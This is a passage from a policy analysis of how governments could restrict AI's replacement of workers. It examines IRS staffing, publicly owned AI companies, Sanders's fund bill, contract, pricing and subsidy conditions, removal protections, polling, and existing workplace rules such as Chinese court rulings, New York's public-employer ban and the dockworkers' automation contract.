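The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, is the best place to look for AI replacing workers, because officials suggested that AI would help make up for its staff losses. *Snapshot Report* (2026), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that 31,273 employees had left by January 2026. Even after some new hiring, staffing was down 28%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told legislators in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would at least partly offset the cuts, according to FedScoop's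 *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. But the cuts also removed people who built and ran these systems. FedScoop reports that the chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. Another model selects suspicious tax returns for audit. It makes auditors more productive but does not replace them, and officials warned that they might have to shelve it because there might be nobody left to carry out the audits.

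Meanwhile, the average time to process a paper return rose from 27 days in fiscal year 2024 to 36 in 2025, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*. The IRS then moved 1,173 employees from other units, without asking for volunteers, to help taxpayers during the 2026 filing season. More than half came from senior grades and kept their pay while doing more junior work. TIGTA also found that the agency had invited 1,262 former employees to return, of whom 422 did, and had filled 2,238 posts for contact representatives, who help taxpayers by phone.

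AI has probably taken over some of the simpler enquiries to the IRS. The Washington Times (2026) reports 25 million sessions with the agency's chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 filing season. But a session may not have replaced a call to a person or solved the taxpayer's problem. The agency would hardly have needed to fill more than 2,000 contact representative posts if the bots had replaced these workers on a large scale. WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) describes a new government-wide recruitment drive by the federal personnel office.

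The federal cuts are evidence that a government will shrink its workforce in the hope that AI can fill the gap, but not that AI filled it. The models of late 2026 are much better than those the IRS had in early 2025, so a similar cut might go more smoothly now. The agency would still need staff to connect the models to old government systems and check their work. Legislators who want to prevent such replacement can restrict their own agencies directly, as New York did with a 2024 law protecting state employees.

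### When the workers belong to someone else

These owners were all making decisions about their own workforces. The Board employed the miners its machines replaced, negotiated with their union and could offer them work at another pit. A state-owned AI company would mostly displace people at other firms. If it sold an agent to a bank, the bank's clerks would have no union agreement with the AI company, which could not move them to another branch.

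The theory of surplus workers also applies differently to a frontier AI company, which has only a few thousand employees. A politician could press the company to overstaff its own offices, but would win more support by persuading it to withhold products that threaten jobs elsewhere. If an agent could replace 100,000 clerks at $5,000 a year each, the company would give up $500 million a year in revenue by refusing to sell it. The clerks would still lose their jobs if employers bought a similar agent from a competitor. A passive investor such as Norway's state fund, which owns small stakes in thousands of companies, could do even less to protect those jobs.

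Oil is a closer parallel to AI than the Board's own machines, because the Board's miners lost work when other organisations chose to buy oil. The government had nationalised the railways, electricity and gas soon after coal, but they switched to oil anyway. From 1961 the government slowed the switch with a tax on fuel oil, partly to protect coal. The tax applied to public power stations and also to private factories, which an instruction to state-owned customers would not have covered.

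The Chinese robot campaign suggests another risk, which is that a government that can order its companies to hold back labour-saving technology can also order them to spread it. Without a rule on jobs in its charter, a state-owned AI company could refuse to sell agents that replace workers under one minister and promote them under the next. Even if the government never interfered, the company would still have the ordinary incentive to sell them, and that incentive would grow if the treasury came to depend on its dividends.

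## Writing a labour rule into ownership or funding

A government that owns or funds an AI company can write a rule on jobs into the company's charter, the government's veto rights, customer terms, prices, the research programme or the conditions of a subsidy. The wording in each case decides whether employers may use the AI to replace people. The clauses in the table are illustrations, not extracts from existing laws.

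| Instrument | Wording that permits replacement | Wording that limits or forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **Charter** | The company shall make AI widely available and raise productivity. | The company shall not sell an agent that does a customer's work without a human worker. |
| **Veto** | The company needs the state's consent to move its headquarters abroad. | The company needs the state's consent to release an agent that completes calls on its own. |
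| **Customer terms** | The customer shall obey employment law. | The customer shall not use the model to do the work of a post it has cut or left vacant in the past two years. |
| **Prices** | All customers pay the same price per task. | A customer that cuts posts pays ten times the standard price. |
| **Research** | Projects shall raise output per worker. | Projects shall raise output without reducing employment at the trial sites. |
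| **Subsidy** | The recipient shall create 50 jobs at its data centre. | The recipient shall repay the grant if it replaces any of its staff with AI. |

A vaguely worded rule usually still lets AI replace workers. If a charter only requires directors to "consider" workers, they can consider the clerks and still sell the agent. A customer could satisfy even the stricter charter clause in the table by keeping one employee to approve 500 of the agent's answers an hour.

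Someone also has to be able to enforce the duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect the public benefit, but only if those suing together own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of its shares if it is listed. A bank clerk who loses her job to an AI agent has no such right, so a charter meant to protect her should name who can sue on her behalf.

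### Seven commissioners and one customer service agent

Senator Sanders's bill, which would put half of each large AI company into a public fund, sets a general mandate rather than a rule on replacing workers. Under the U.S. Senate text, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors. The commission would have to consult the labour secretary and promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals. Sanders's office says Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", but the commissioners would decide whether to do so.

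Suppose one of the companies has built an agent that handles customer service calls from start to finish. Employers would use it to replace 400,000 representatives who cost $50,000 a year each. The company would charge $10,000 per replaced worker and spend $2,500 on running the agent. If each representative then finds a job that pays $20,000 less, the yearly results are:

| | Calculation | Result |
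|---|---|---|
| **Company's profit** | 400,000 × $7,500 | $3 billion |
| **Public fund's half** | ½ × $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **Employers' saving** | 400,000 × $40,000 | $16 billion |
| **Workers' loss** | 400,000 × $20,000 | $8 billion |

The bill does not define whose welfare counts as worker welfare. The standard seems to require the commission to block the agent, but a commissioner could take it to mean the welfare of the AI company's own staff, who would benefit from a successful product, or of all American workers, many of whom would welcome shorter waits on hold.

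Financial solvency is just as unclear, because it could refer to the fund or to the companies. A profitable company can give up one product and stay solvent, so a strict reading would not require it to sell the product. However, the bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value every year, or $350 billion if the fund is worth $7 trillion. The bill does not require the commission to sell shares to raise this money, so most of it would have to come from dividends. Commissioners who had to find that much would be reluctant to turn down a product that earns billions.

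The other goals do not settle whether the sale should go ahead. Public safety matters little when the agent explains a phone bill and a great deal when someone calls to report a gas leak. The agent would use electricity in data centres and save some in offices. Fair competition might even favour the sale, because the commission could not coordinate a refusal by all the companies, and rivals would take the market if only one refused.

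Seven commissioners acting in good faith could therefore approve the agent, block it, or allow only a version that drafts answers for a human, all within the mandate. The bill shields the fund's directors from lawsuits over decisions that advance the five goals, even at the expense of profit. This would protect a director whether they blocked the agent for the sake of workers or approved it for the sake of solvency. If the commission approved the agent, the fund's $1.5 billion would come to $3,750 for each displaced representative, less than a fifth of what each had lost.

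The commission might also lack the power to stop the sale. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes an op-ed in which Sanders promises the government "equal representation on each company's board" so that it can block harmful decisions. With half the seats, the public directors could defeat any motion, because a tied vote fails. But managers usually release products without asking the board. If the public directors proposed to stop the agent, a tie would defeat their motion too, and the managers could go ahead. The bill would have to require companies to get the board's approval before releasing such agents.

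Congress could also define the goals. It could permit AI to replace workers by writing that worker welfare "means the pay and conditions of the companies' own employees". It could limit replacement by defining worker welfare to cover "the employment and earnings of all workers in the United States, including those at the companies' customers", and by giving worker welfare priority over profit unless the company would otherwise fail.

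The best defence of the vaguer mandate is that Congress can't foresee what agents will do in five years, while commissioners can judge each product when it is ready. A strict rule might block an agent that answers calls nobody answers now. But if Congress leaves these decisions to the commissioners, the public needs to see what they decide, and the bill's reporting requirement contains a drafting error. It requires a yearly report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, yet the bill bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so read literally, the report would cover nobody. The commission would still have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but shareholders rarely vote on products.

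### Terms for customers

A clause in the customer's contract would apply to the employer directly, however the AI company's board votes. Small differences in wording matter here too, as in the case of the call centre that buys a tool for drafting answers, finds that 80 representatives can now do the work of 100, and does not fill 20 posts as people leave.

| The contract forbids the customer to | Is the call centre in breach? |
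|---|---|
| Dismiss anyone because of the model | No, because the 20 left on their own |
| Let the model complete calls without a human | No, because a human takes every call |
| Leave posts vacant because of the model | Yes |
| Employ fewer representatives than before | Yes, even if it had simply lost customers |

A drafter who wants to protect existing workers could choose the first clause. The third also protects young people looking for a first job, which matters because AI has so far affected employment mostly through hiring. But it requires someone to work out why a post is vacant. The fourth is the easiest to check, but also the most likely to punish a firm for something unrelated to AI.

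The AI company is poorly placed to check whether its customers follow the labour rule, because it can't see their payrolls and loses revenue whenever it cuts a customer off. The contract could require customers to certify their staff numbers every year, and could let their employees sue over a breach.

Sanders's bill would provide another source of information by requiring any business that bought more than about $25 million of AI services, chips or robots in a year to report the amount and the seller to the tax authorities. The reports are meant to identify AI companies that owe the tax. If Congress added a question about how many jobs the purchases had affected, labour officials could also use the reports to identify the largest buyers and check the job figures they gave.

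### What a single seller could charge

A state that controlled the only supplier of capable agents could slow replacement without any contract clause, simply by charging more. Suppose there are 100,000 call centre jobs that cost employers $50,000 a year each. An agent can do some of these jobs easily, but others only with expensive supervision, so fewer employers buy it as the price rises:

jobs replaced = 100,000 × (1 − price / $50,000)

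The agent costs $5,000 a year to run. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition pushes the price down to about that cost, and employers replace 90,000 workers. A single seller would make no profit at $5,000, which only covers its costs, or at $50,000, where nobody buys. With this demand, its profit is highest halfway between those prices, at $27,500. Employers then replace 45,000 workers, half as many as under competition, even though the seller cares only about profit.

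A state seller that wanted to protect more jobs could charge $45,000, and employers would replace only 10,000 workers. Its profit would fall from about $1 billion to $400 million, which would cost the treasury roughly $600 million a year.

Now suppose a rival sells a worse agent for $5,000, and its mistakes cost the employer another $10,000. Employers will then pay the state at most $15,000 for its better agent, and at that price they replace 70,000 workers. If the rival's agent is just as good, the limit falls to $5,000 and they replace 90,000. If the state kept its high price, it would lose its customers without saving any more jobs.

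| Seller's situation | Price | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **State monopoly that protects jobs** | $45,000 | 10,000 |
| **Monopoly that maximises profit** | $27,500 | 45,000 |
| **Monopoly that loses its position to a worse rival** | $15,000 | 70,000 |
| **Equally good competitors** | $5,000 | 90,000 |

Employers can choose between several companies and many open-weight models, so a publicly owned OpenAI could not do this alone. The state would have to merge the frontier companies, keep out foreign ones and stop employers from running models they have already downloaded. An automation tax raises the price of replacement without requiring a monopoly, because employers owe the tax whichever model they use.

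High prices also discourage harmless uses. A clinic that wants to see more patients without dismissing anyone would pay the same $45,000 as a bank that wants to replace its clerks. The seller could offer a discount to buyers like the clinic, but then banks would have a reason to hide their plans to cut staff.

Computing quotas can separate the two more easily, at least while computing power is scarce. If a state laboratory sold its capacity to the highest bidder, employers with large wage bills would probably buy most of it. The laboratory could instead reserve 70% for medicine, research and public services and sell the rest. An employer that could not get capacity there could still buy it from a competing provider.

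### Research grants and subsidies

A research programme that aims to raise output per worker can accidentally reward replacing workers, because a laboratory can meet the aim with tools that let workplaces do the same work with fewer people. To favour augmentation, the funder could test each tool at a random half of the participating workplaces. It would pay the second half of the grant only if output rose at the workplaces using the tool and employment there did not fall compared with the others. An employer could still get around the test by delaying job cuts until the trial ended.

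The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered American chipmakers $39 billion in incentives, with employment conditions attached. Recipients had to pay construction workers the locally prevailing wage and commit to training, and companies that asked for more than $150 million also had to plan for childcare. These conditions improved jobs at the new factories but did not limit automation. Under the act's strictest repayment clause, which concerned security, a company that significantly expanded chip production in China within ten years could have to return the whole award. Congress could use the same kind of clause to protect jobs.

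It came closer during the pandemic. The Paycheck Protection Program lent money to small firms and forgave the loans if they kept their staff. In general, a firm that went from 100 full-time workers to 80 could have no more than 80% of its loan forgiven. The formula was simple, but many borrowers would have kept their workers anyway. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that the programme cost $169,000 to $258,000 for each job it preserved for a year.

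The airline rescue of 2020 set a different condition, banning involuntary furloughs and pay cuts until September 30. While the ban held, airlines reduced their staff through buyouts and early retirement. The day after it expired, American and United began furloughing about 32,000 people. A ban on dismissals can therefore work while it lasts, but it does not stop an employer from cutting staff in other ways or waiting for it to expire.

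Requiring a company to repay a subsidy if it replaces staff with AI also deters replacement only if the subsidy is large compared with the saving, or if the contract adds a penalty. Suppose a bank has received a $10 million grant on these terms. If it replaces 1,000 clerks, who each cost $50,000 a year, with an AI agent that does the same work for $5,000 per clerk, it saves $45 million a year. After repaying the grant, it is still $35 million ahead in the first year.

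A grant condition that covered only an AI company's own staff would apply to few workers compared with the number its customers employ. To cover those workers too, the grant would have to require the company to include a labour clause in its contracts with customers.

Legislators could instead deny public money to employers that replace workers with AI. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in 2025, takes this approach to offshoring. A company that moved its call centre abroad would go on a public list and lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans. For AI, the bill only requires companies to tell callers when they use it and to offer a transfer to a human, so a company that replaced its call centre workers with AI would remain eligible for the money. Congress could treat the two cases alike by adding "or replaces with artificial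 intelligence" to the conditions for going on the list.

Conditions on public money can also weaken labour rules. The law firm Ogletree describes a 2025 Senate proposal to offer states $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure if they promised not to enforce limits on AI for ten years. A state that accepted the money might have had to suspend its own rules on replacing workers with AI. The Senate dropped the proposal, but a future Congress could revive it.

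### What the next government can undo

To protect its commissioners from a hostile president, Sanders's bill would give them five-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to the National Constitution Center, members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection from removal, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Trump v. Slaughter* eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill.

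According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court held that the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. On the same day, it upheld protection from dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could hardly claim. Supporters of the bill could argue that the commission would be acting as an investor when it voted its shares, not exercising executive power. That argument looks weak because the commission would sit inside the Treasury and impose goals set by Congress on private companies.

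If the protection failed, a new president could dismiss all seven commissioners at once. The president would have to choose four successors from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. The U.S. Senate summary of the bill promises "bipartisan names", but the text does not require either leader to list anyone from the other party. It requires consultation with both parties on five of the seats and limits each party to four. The labour commissioner would come from the majority leader's list, so a party that opposed limits on replacing workers could choose someone who shared its view.

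Even a president who respected the five-year terms could eventually replace all seven commissioners. The bill does not stagger the terms, so if the first commissioners took office together, their seats would all fall vacant at the same time. Congress could avoid this by giving the first commissioners terms of different lengths.

The Congressional Research Service suggests two other safeguards that the ruling appears to leave open, a quorum and a supermajority for decisions. Since one party can hold only four seats, a decision that required five votes would need at least one from outside that party. This would protect jobs if the commission needed five votes to approve a replacement agent, because it would approve few, but not if it needed five votes to block one.

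A minimum attendance rule also needs a default for when too few commissioners are available to vote. Otherwise a president could stop the commission from voting by dismissing four commissioners and leaving their seats empty, and the private shareholders would decide. The law could keep existing limits on replacing human labour in force until the commission can act again.

Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that rules on tenure never made officials truly independent. He wants accredited private testers to measure the risks of AI and politicians to make the decisions. He is writing about safety, but the same division of roles could work for jobs. If an independent body published an estimate of how many people each AI agent had displaced, a president could still allow the agent but would find it harder to deny the effect.

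A later Congress can repeal any labour rule that an earlier one wrote into a statute, but contracts are harder to undo. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed rules it had promised to savings institutions. That precedent would help a company whose subsidy a new government cancelled, but it would do little for workers, because the government and the AI company could agree to remove a clause against replacing them.

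Someone outside the government would therefore have to hold a veto. Fortune (2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration has stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including golden shares. The next administration will inherit these and can use them for its own purposes. The state could instead give a golden share to a trust whose trustees come from unions, employers and consumer groups. The trust could veto changes to the labour clause whoever was president, unless Congress passed a law to override it.

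The objection is that voters should be able to change their minds. A clause written for the call centres of 2026 might prevent something useful in 2036, and the trustees would not face an election. As a reasonable compromise, the veto could expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Binding future governments matters more when a law limits AI's replacement of workers than when it permits replacement. A new government can lift a limit in a day, but restoring it later will not bring back the workers dismissed in the meantime. A law could reduce this imbalance by delaying the removal of any limit for two years, so that voters could object at the next congressional election. Congress could also repeal the delay, but it would have to do so openly.

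Congress can also override state laws. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a bipartisan House draft that would displace state AI laws while adding federal rules on layoffs. A state might have a better chance of keeping a condition on its own grants than a general ban, because courts often give states more freedom when they spend their own money.

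### What voters support

Public support for government ownership varies greatly with the question asked. In August 2025, just after the government announced its Intel stake, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to "take a significant ownership stake in a private ...", while 56% disapproved.

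More people were in favour when the same pollster described the actual deal. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) called Intel "financially troubled" and explained that the government would receive 10% of its stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants. 43% were in favour and 38% against. In another poll that month, reported by The Washington Times (2025), 62% agreed that the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. The polls used different samples, but the results suggest that people accept public ownership more readily as a return on public money.

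Sanders's proposal polls even higher, although the public would pay nothing for the shares. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked adults about a bill that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock" to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% among the half of the sample who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the half who read that Sanders had. Even with his name attached, 48% of Republicans supported it (Verasight, 2026).

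These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. The question did not mention that the fund would vote its shares or that existing investors would lose half their claim on the company, and it had no "not sure" option. When Verasight included that option in a question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose it.

Limits on replacement are less popular when they take the form of a ban. The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code* asked in 2026 about banning the use of AI to replace human workers in various professions. Only the ban for software engineering had more supporters than opponents, by 44% to 41%. Manufacturing was tied at 44%, and for many other professions opponents led by more than ten points. On average across the professions, support for a ban was 9.5 points higher among people aged 18 to 29 than among those aged 45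 to 64.

Taxes and help for workers have much broader support. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters in which 84% favoured free training for displaced workers. In the same poll, 79% supported rules that would force companies to share AI's productivity gains with their workers through higher pay, stronger benefits and shorter hours. The least popular proposal, taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money for an unemployment fund, still had 69% support. An advocacy group, Working Families Power, commissioned the poll, and working-class voters have more reason than most to want these policies. But in a Milken Institute-Harris poll in Fortune (2026), 80% of Americans also wanted the government to start preparing programmes for displaced workers now.

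Most Americans in a CBS News poll, including majorities in every age group, doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. A proposal that gives people shares may therefore be easier to pass than one that also lets officials decide which AI agents a company can sell.

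## Restricting replacement at the workplace and enforcing the limit

An employer can avoid a labour rule in one AI company's charter or customer contract by buying from another company. A rule that binds the employer is harder to avoid, because it applies whichever model the employer uses and whoever owns the developer. Such rules forbid dismissals, require a human in certain roles, make the employer bargain or give notice, or tax the replacement of workers. Several are already in force. Most protect current employees, although AI seems to have affected hiring more than dismissals so far.

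### Limits on dismissal

China's Labor Contract Law does not mention AI, but it lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to continue and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Two employers have relied on this clause after replacing a worker with AI, and both lost their cases.

A technology company in Beijing automated its collection of map data and closed the department of a Mr Liu, who had worked there since 2009. It dismissed him in December 2024, and the city's arbitration commission ruled the dismissal wrongful, according to L&E Global (2026). Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that city officials published the decision a year later in a list of ten typical cases, which gives other employers a good idea of how arbitrators will rule.

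In Hangzhou, language models took over the job of a worker named Zhou. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month and dismissed him when he refused, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). He won in arbitration and in two courts. Fisher Phillips' *Chinese Court Rules Employer Can’t Fire Worker Because AI Took His Job* reports that the higher court ruled for him in April 2026 on the grounds that replacing staff with AI is not a major change in objective circumstances and that the pay cut in the company's offer was unreasonable.

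These rulings make replacement more expensive without preventing it. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the court ordered Zhou's employer to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000. That is about 17 months of the salary the employer had offered him, which a company might willingly pay if it expected the AI to do the job for years. The court also noted that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty, according to *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (OPB, 2026). An employer with falling sales would therefore have a better defence.

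The same law permits larger layoffs after a major technological innovation. An employer that wants to dismiss at least 20 people, or a tenth of its staff, must first try to change their contracts, consult the workforce and report its plan to the labour authorities. A large layoff because of AI may therefore be easier to defend than a single dismissal.

New York has a stricter rule, but only for public employers. The rule first covered state agencies, under the 2024 law, and legislators have since extended it to schools, public universities and local governments. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) prohibits uses of AI that result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees, in shorter hours or lower pay, or in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. The rule expires on July 1, 2028.

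An agency can break the ban on transferring duties even if every employee keeps the same job and pay. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law, argues that the ban therefore prevents almost any productivity gain from AI. That is probably too strong, because the law covers only AI systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affecting the public. A tool that drafts letters for a caseworker to check may not be covered. But the law doesn't define "displacement", and the think tank found no reported dispute in which a court or agency had interpreted the term. Cautious managers may avoid useful tools until a court or agency does so.

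### Requiring a human in the role

A 2025 Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed humans and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Because the law protects the role of therapist rather than the people who currently hold it, it also applies to new companies that have no therapists to dismiss.

But the law does not set the number of jobs. Illinois allows AI to take over notes and scheduling. If that lets each therapist see 30 patients a week instead of 25, a clinic with 1,000 weekly patients needs 34 therapists instead of 40.

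The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios set a minimum of three to six writers for many television series, depending on the number of episodes. Under the agreement, AI-generated text did not count as literary material, so a studio could not treat the model as the writer and pay a human only for a rewrite. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won performers the right to consent and be paid when a studio made a digital copy of them. A studio that invented a synthetic performer to play a human part only had to notify the union and bargain. The agreements ran until May and June 2026, and later ones may have changed these terms.

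Requiring human drivers has proved harder. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained operator in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A therapist under the Illinois law still does most of the work, whereas an operator in a self-driving truck would mostly watch. As machines become more capable, such rules become more expensive relative to the useful work the human does.

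### Bargaining before the technology arrives

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts probably have the strictest contract on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed it with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers. It covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and runs until September 30, 2030.

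USMX's *Master Contract* forbids "fully-automated" terminals and container equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction". Alone, this would be a weak limit, since one person supervising many machines is still human interaction. The staffing rules are much stronger. Before an employer buys technology that would change jobs or reduce hours, it must negotiate staffing with the local union. The two sides have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the matter. Any dispute still unresolved goes to an arbitrator.

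The contract requires at least one operator for each new yard crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. That operator may work remotely, but the contract bans remote operation of the much larger cranes that load and unload ships.

Fortune (2025) reports that the contract gives ports more leeway to modernise, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* emphasises that the contract guarantees jobs where a port automates partially. Both descriptions are fair, because a port can usually install a new machine if it also employs the workers the contract requires for it.

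The union can demand an audit of any new technology, and a terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A full-time dockworker on the top rate of $54 an hour earns about $112,000 a year before overtime, so the fine exceeds the wages saved unless the technology replaces more than 32 such workers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may also withhold labour.

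Few workers have as much bargaining power as the dockworkers, who got their contract after a three-day strike that stopped container traffic at major ports. If an AI agent can already handle a bank's calls, a strike by the bank's clerks might only speed up their replacement, so they would do better to bargain before the agent is ready.

Public employees in New York can also use general bargaining law. In September 2025 a union filed a complaint against the Nassau County district attorney's office, alleging that automated systems had taken over case entry and reduced its members' overtime without negotiation. A bill described in BillTrack50's *NY S10025* (2026) would require state-level public employers to give unions 12 months' notice before they start to buy AI. It has been in committee since May. Because new models come out every few months, an agency would often have to give notice before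 the product it wanted to buy existed.

### Layoff notices and reports

American layoff-notice laws let employers lay off staff as long as they give warning. The federal law applies when an employer with at least 100 staff lays off 50 or more at one site. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, New York's version applies to employers with at least 50 full-time staff. It covers layoffs of at least 25 people if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, and layoffs of at least 250 people whatever their share.

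Since March 2025, New York has also asked employers whether automation contributed to the layoffs. According to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers in almost a year, covering nearly 28,300 employees. None of the employers gave AI as a reason. Connecticut began requiring a similar disclosure on October 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

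MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* lists proposals in five more states as of August 2026. New Jersey's bill would require 90 days' notice when AI causes more than 25 layoffs, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee. If an AI that costs $5,000 a year replaces a clerk paid $50,000 a year, the employer saves $3,000 in about 24 days. Minnesota's bill would entitle affected employees to 90 days of transitional employment. In California, Governor Newsom has ordered a review of the state's layoff notice law, as Burns (2026) explains in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*.

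New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it by early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). She has until the end of the year to decide. The act would apply to businesses in the state that have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. Each year they would estimate how many people AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of AI, and how many previously filled posts they had decided not to fill. A business that failed to report could owe up to $500 a day.

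Critics quoted in the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) doubt that employers can answer these questions. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that the bill does not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them more productive. He is right that the line is blurred, but this is a reason to ask about posts rather than the type of AI. The call centre's tool only drafted answers, but it still left 20 posts empty. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* raises the harder problem of deciding whether a post is empty because of AI.

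Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, suggests getting data from AI labs instead. The labs could report which tasks customers hand over to AI, and could do so much sooner than an annual survey. But they cannot see their customers' payrolls, so the state would still need information from employers.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which was still in committee when its text appeared. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and unfilled posts every quarter. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

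### Charges on replacement

New York's proposed Workforce Stabilization Act would impose a surcharge of 2% of business income on certain companies, including those that displace more than a set number of employees with AI. The bill is in committee, according to the summary in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5429A*. Business income is a poor measure of how many workers a company replaces. A company with $100 million in income would owe $2 million whether it exceeded the limit by one worker or by 500, and it would recover that amount by replacing 45 workers if it saved $45,000 on each. A company with no profit would presumably owe nothing.

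Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the AI Labor Information Act, originally wanted it to include a tax on replacing workers. She removed the tax because she had no clear answer when people asked where the money would go.

The dockworkers have had something close to an automation tax since 1960. Shipping containers allowed factories and warehouses to pack goods far from the port, which eliminated much of the handling of loose cargo. The contract includes three charges of $1 per ton on containerised cargo that union members do not pack or unpack, with lower rates on some ships. The charges on a container with 20 tons of cargo total up to $60. The money pays for extra wages and health care.

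If a charge on cargo depends only on its weight and who packed it, an auditor can check it without proving why a job disappeared. The equivalent for AI would be a small charge on every call or insurance claim that no human handled. Most of the evidence would come from call logs, although a company could still avoid the charge by paying someone to click "approve" thousands of times a day.

### A firm that stops hiring

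Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clerks and loses 12% of them each year to retirement and other jobs. It stops hiring and lets AI take over the work of those who leave. After three years it has

1,000 × 0.88³ ≈ 681 clerks

The insurer has eliminated 319 posts without dismissing anyone. If each clerk cost $50,000 a year and the AI costs $5,000 per post, the insurer saves about $14.4 million a year. The people who would have got these jobs lose out, and most of them will never know it.

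The table shows how each rule would treat an employer it covered that did the same.

| Rule | Status | Effect on an employer that stops hiring |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese dismissal law** | In force | None, since it dismisses nobody |
| **New York's ban for public employers** | In force until July 2028 | Probably forbids it, since AI takes over existing duties |
| **Illinois therapy law** | In force | Keeps therapy human, but sets no number of therapists |
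| **Dockworkers' contract** | In force until September 2030 | Requires a staffing decision before the purchase |
| **New York and Connecticut layoff notices** | In force | None, since there is no layoff |
| **AI Labor Information Act** | Passed, but unsigned in early September 2026 | Requires a report on the empty posts |
| **New Jersey's 90-day notice** | Proposed | None, since there is no layoff |
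| **New York's 2% surcharge** | Proposed | Depends on whether an empty post counts as a displaced employee |

Only the New York ban and the dockworkers' contract would do much to stop the insurer, and neither covers insurers. The New York ban also has a gap. If the last employee who did a task retires and the agency buys AI to do it a year later, the agency could argue that no employee "currently" performs the task. The original 2024 law would have closed this gap by also barring agencies from giving AI "future duties" that employees would ordinarily perform, but legislators deleted that clause before it took effect.

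A government that wanted to stop the insurer could require it to refill some of its vacancies. If the insurer had to refill half, its workforce would shrink by 6% a year, leaving 831 clerks after three years. The government could check compliance using payroll records. But the rule would also make a company with falling sales hire people it did not need.

Inspectors could instead estimate how many clerks the insurer would have had without AI. If similar insurers that do not use AI cut 5% of their clerks over the same three years, the expected number is 950, and AI accounts for about 269 of the missing posts. If the insurer has also lost a fifth of its customers, it would have needed only about 800 clerks anyway, and AI accounts for 119. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with insurers that do not use AI, and before long there may be none left. It would be good enough for statistics,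 but a company facing a large fine could easily challenge it in court.

### Contractors, new firms and foreign suppliers

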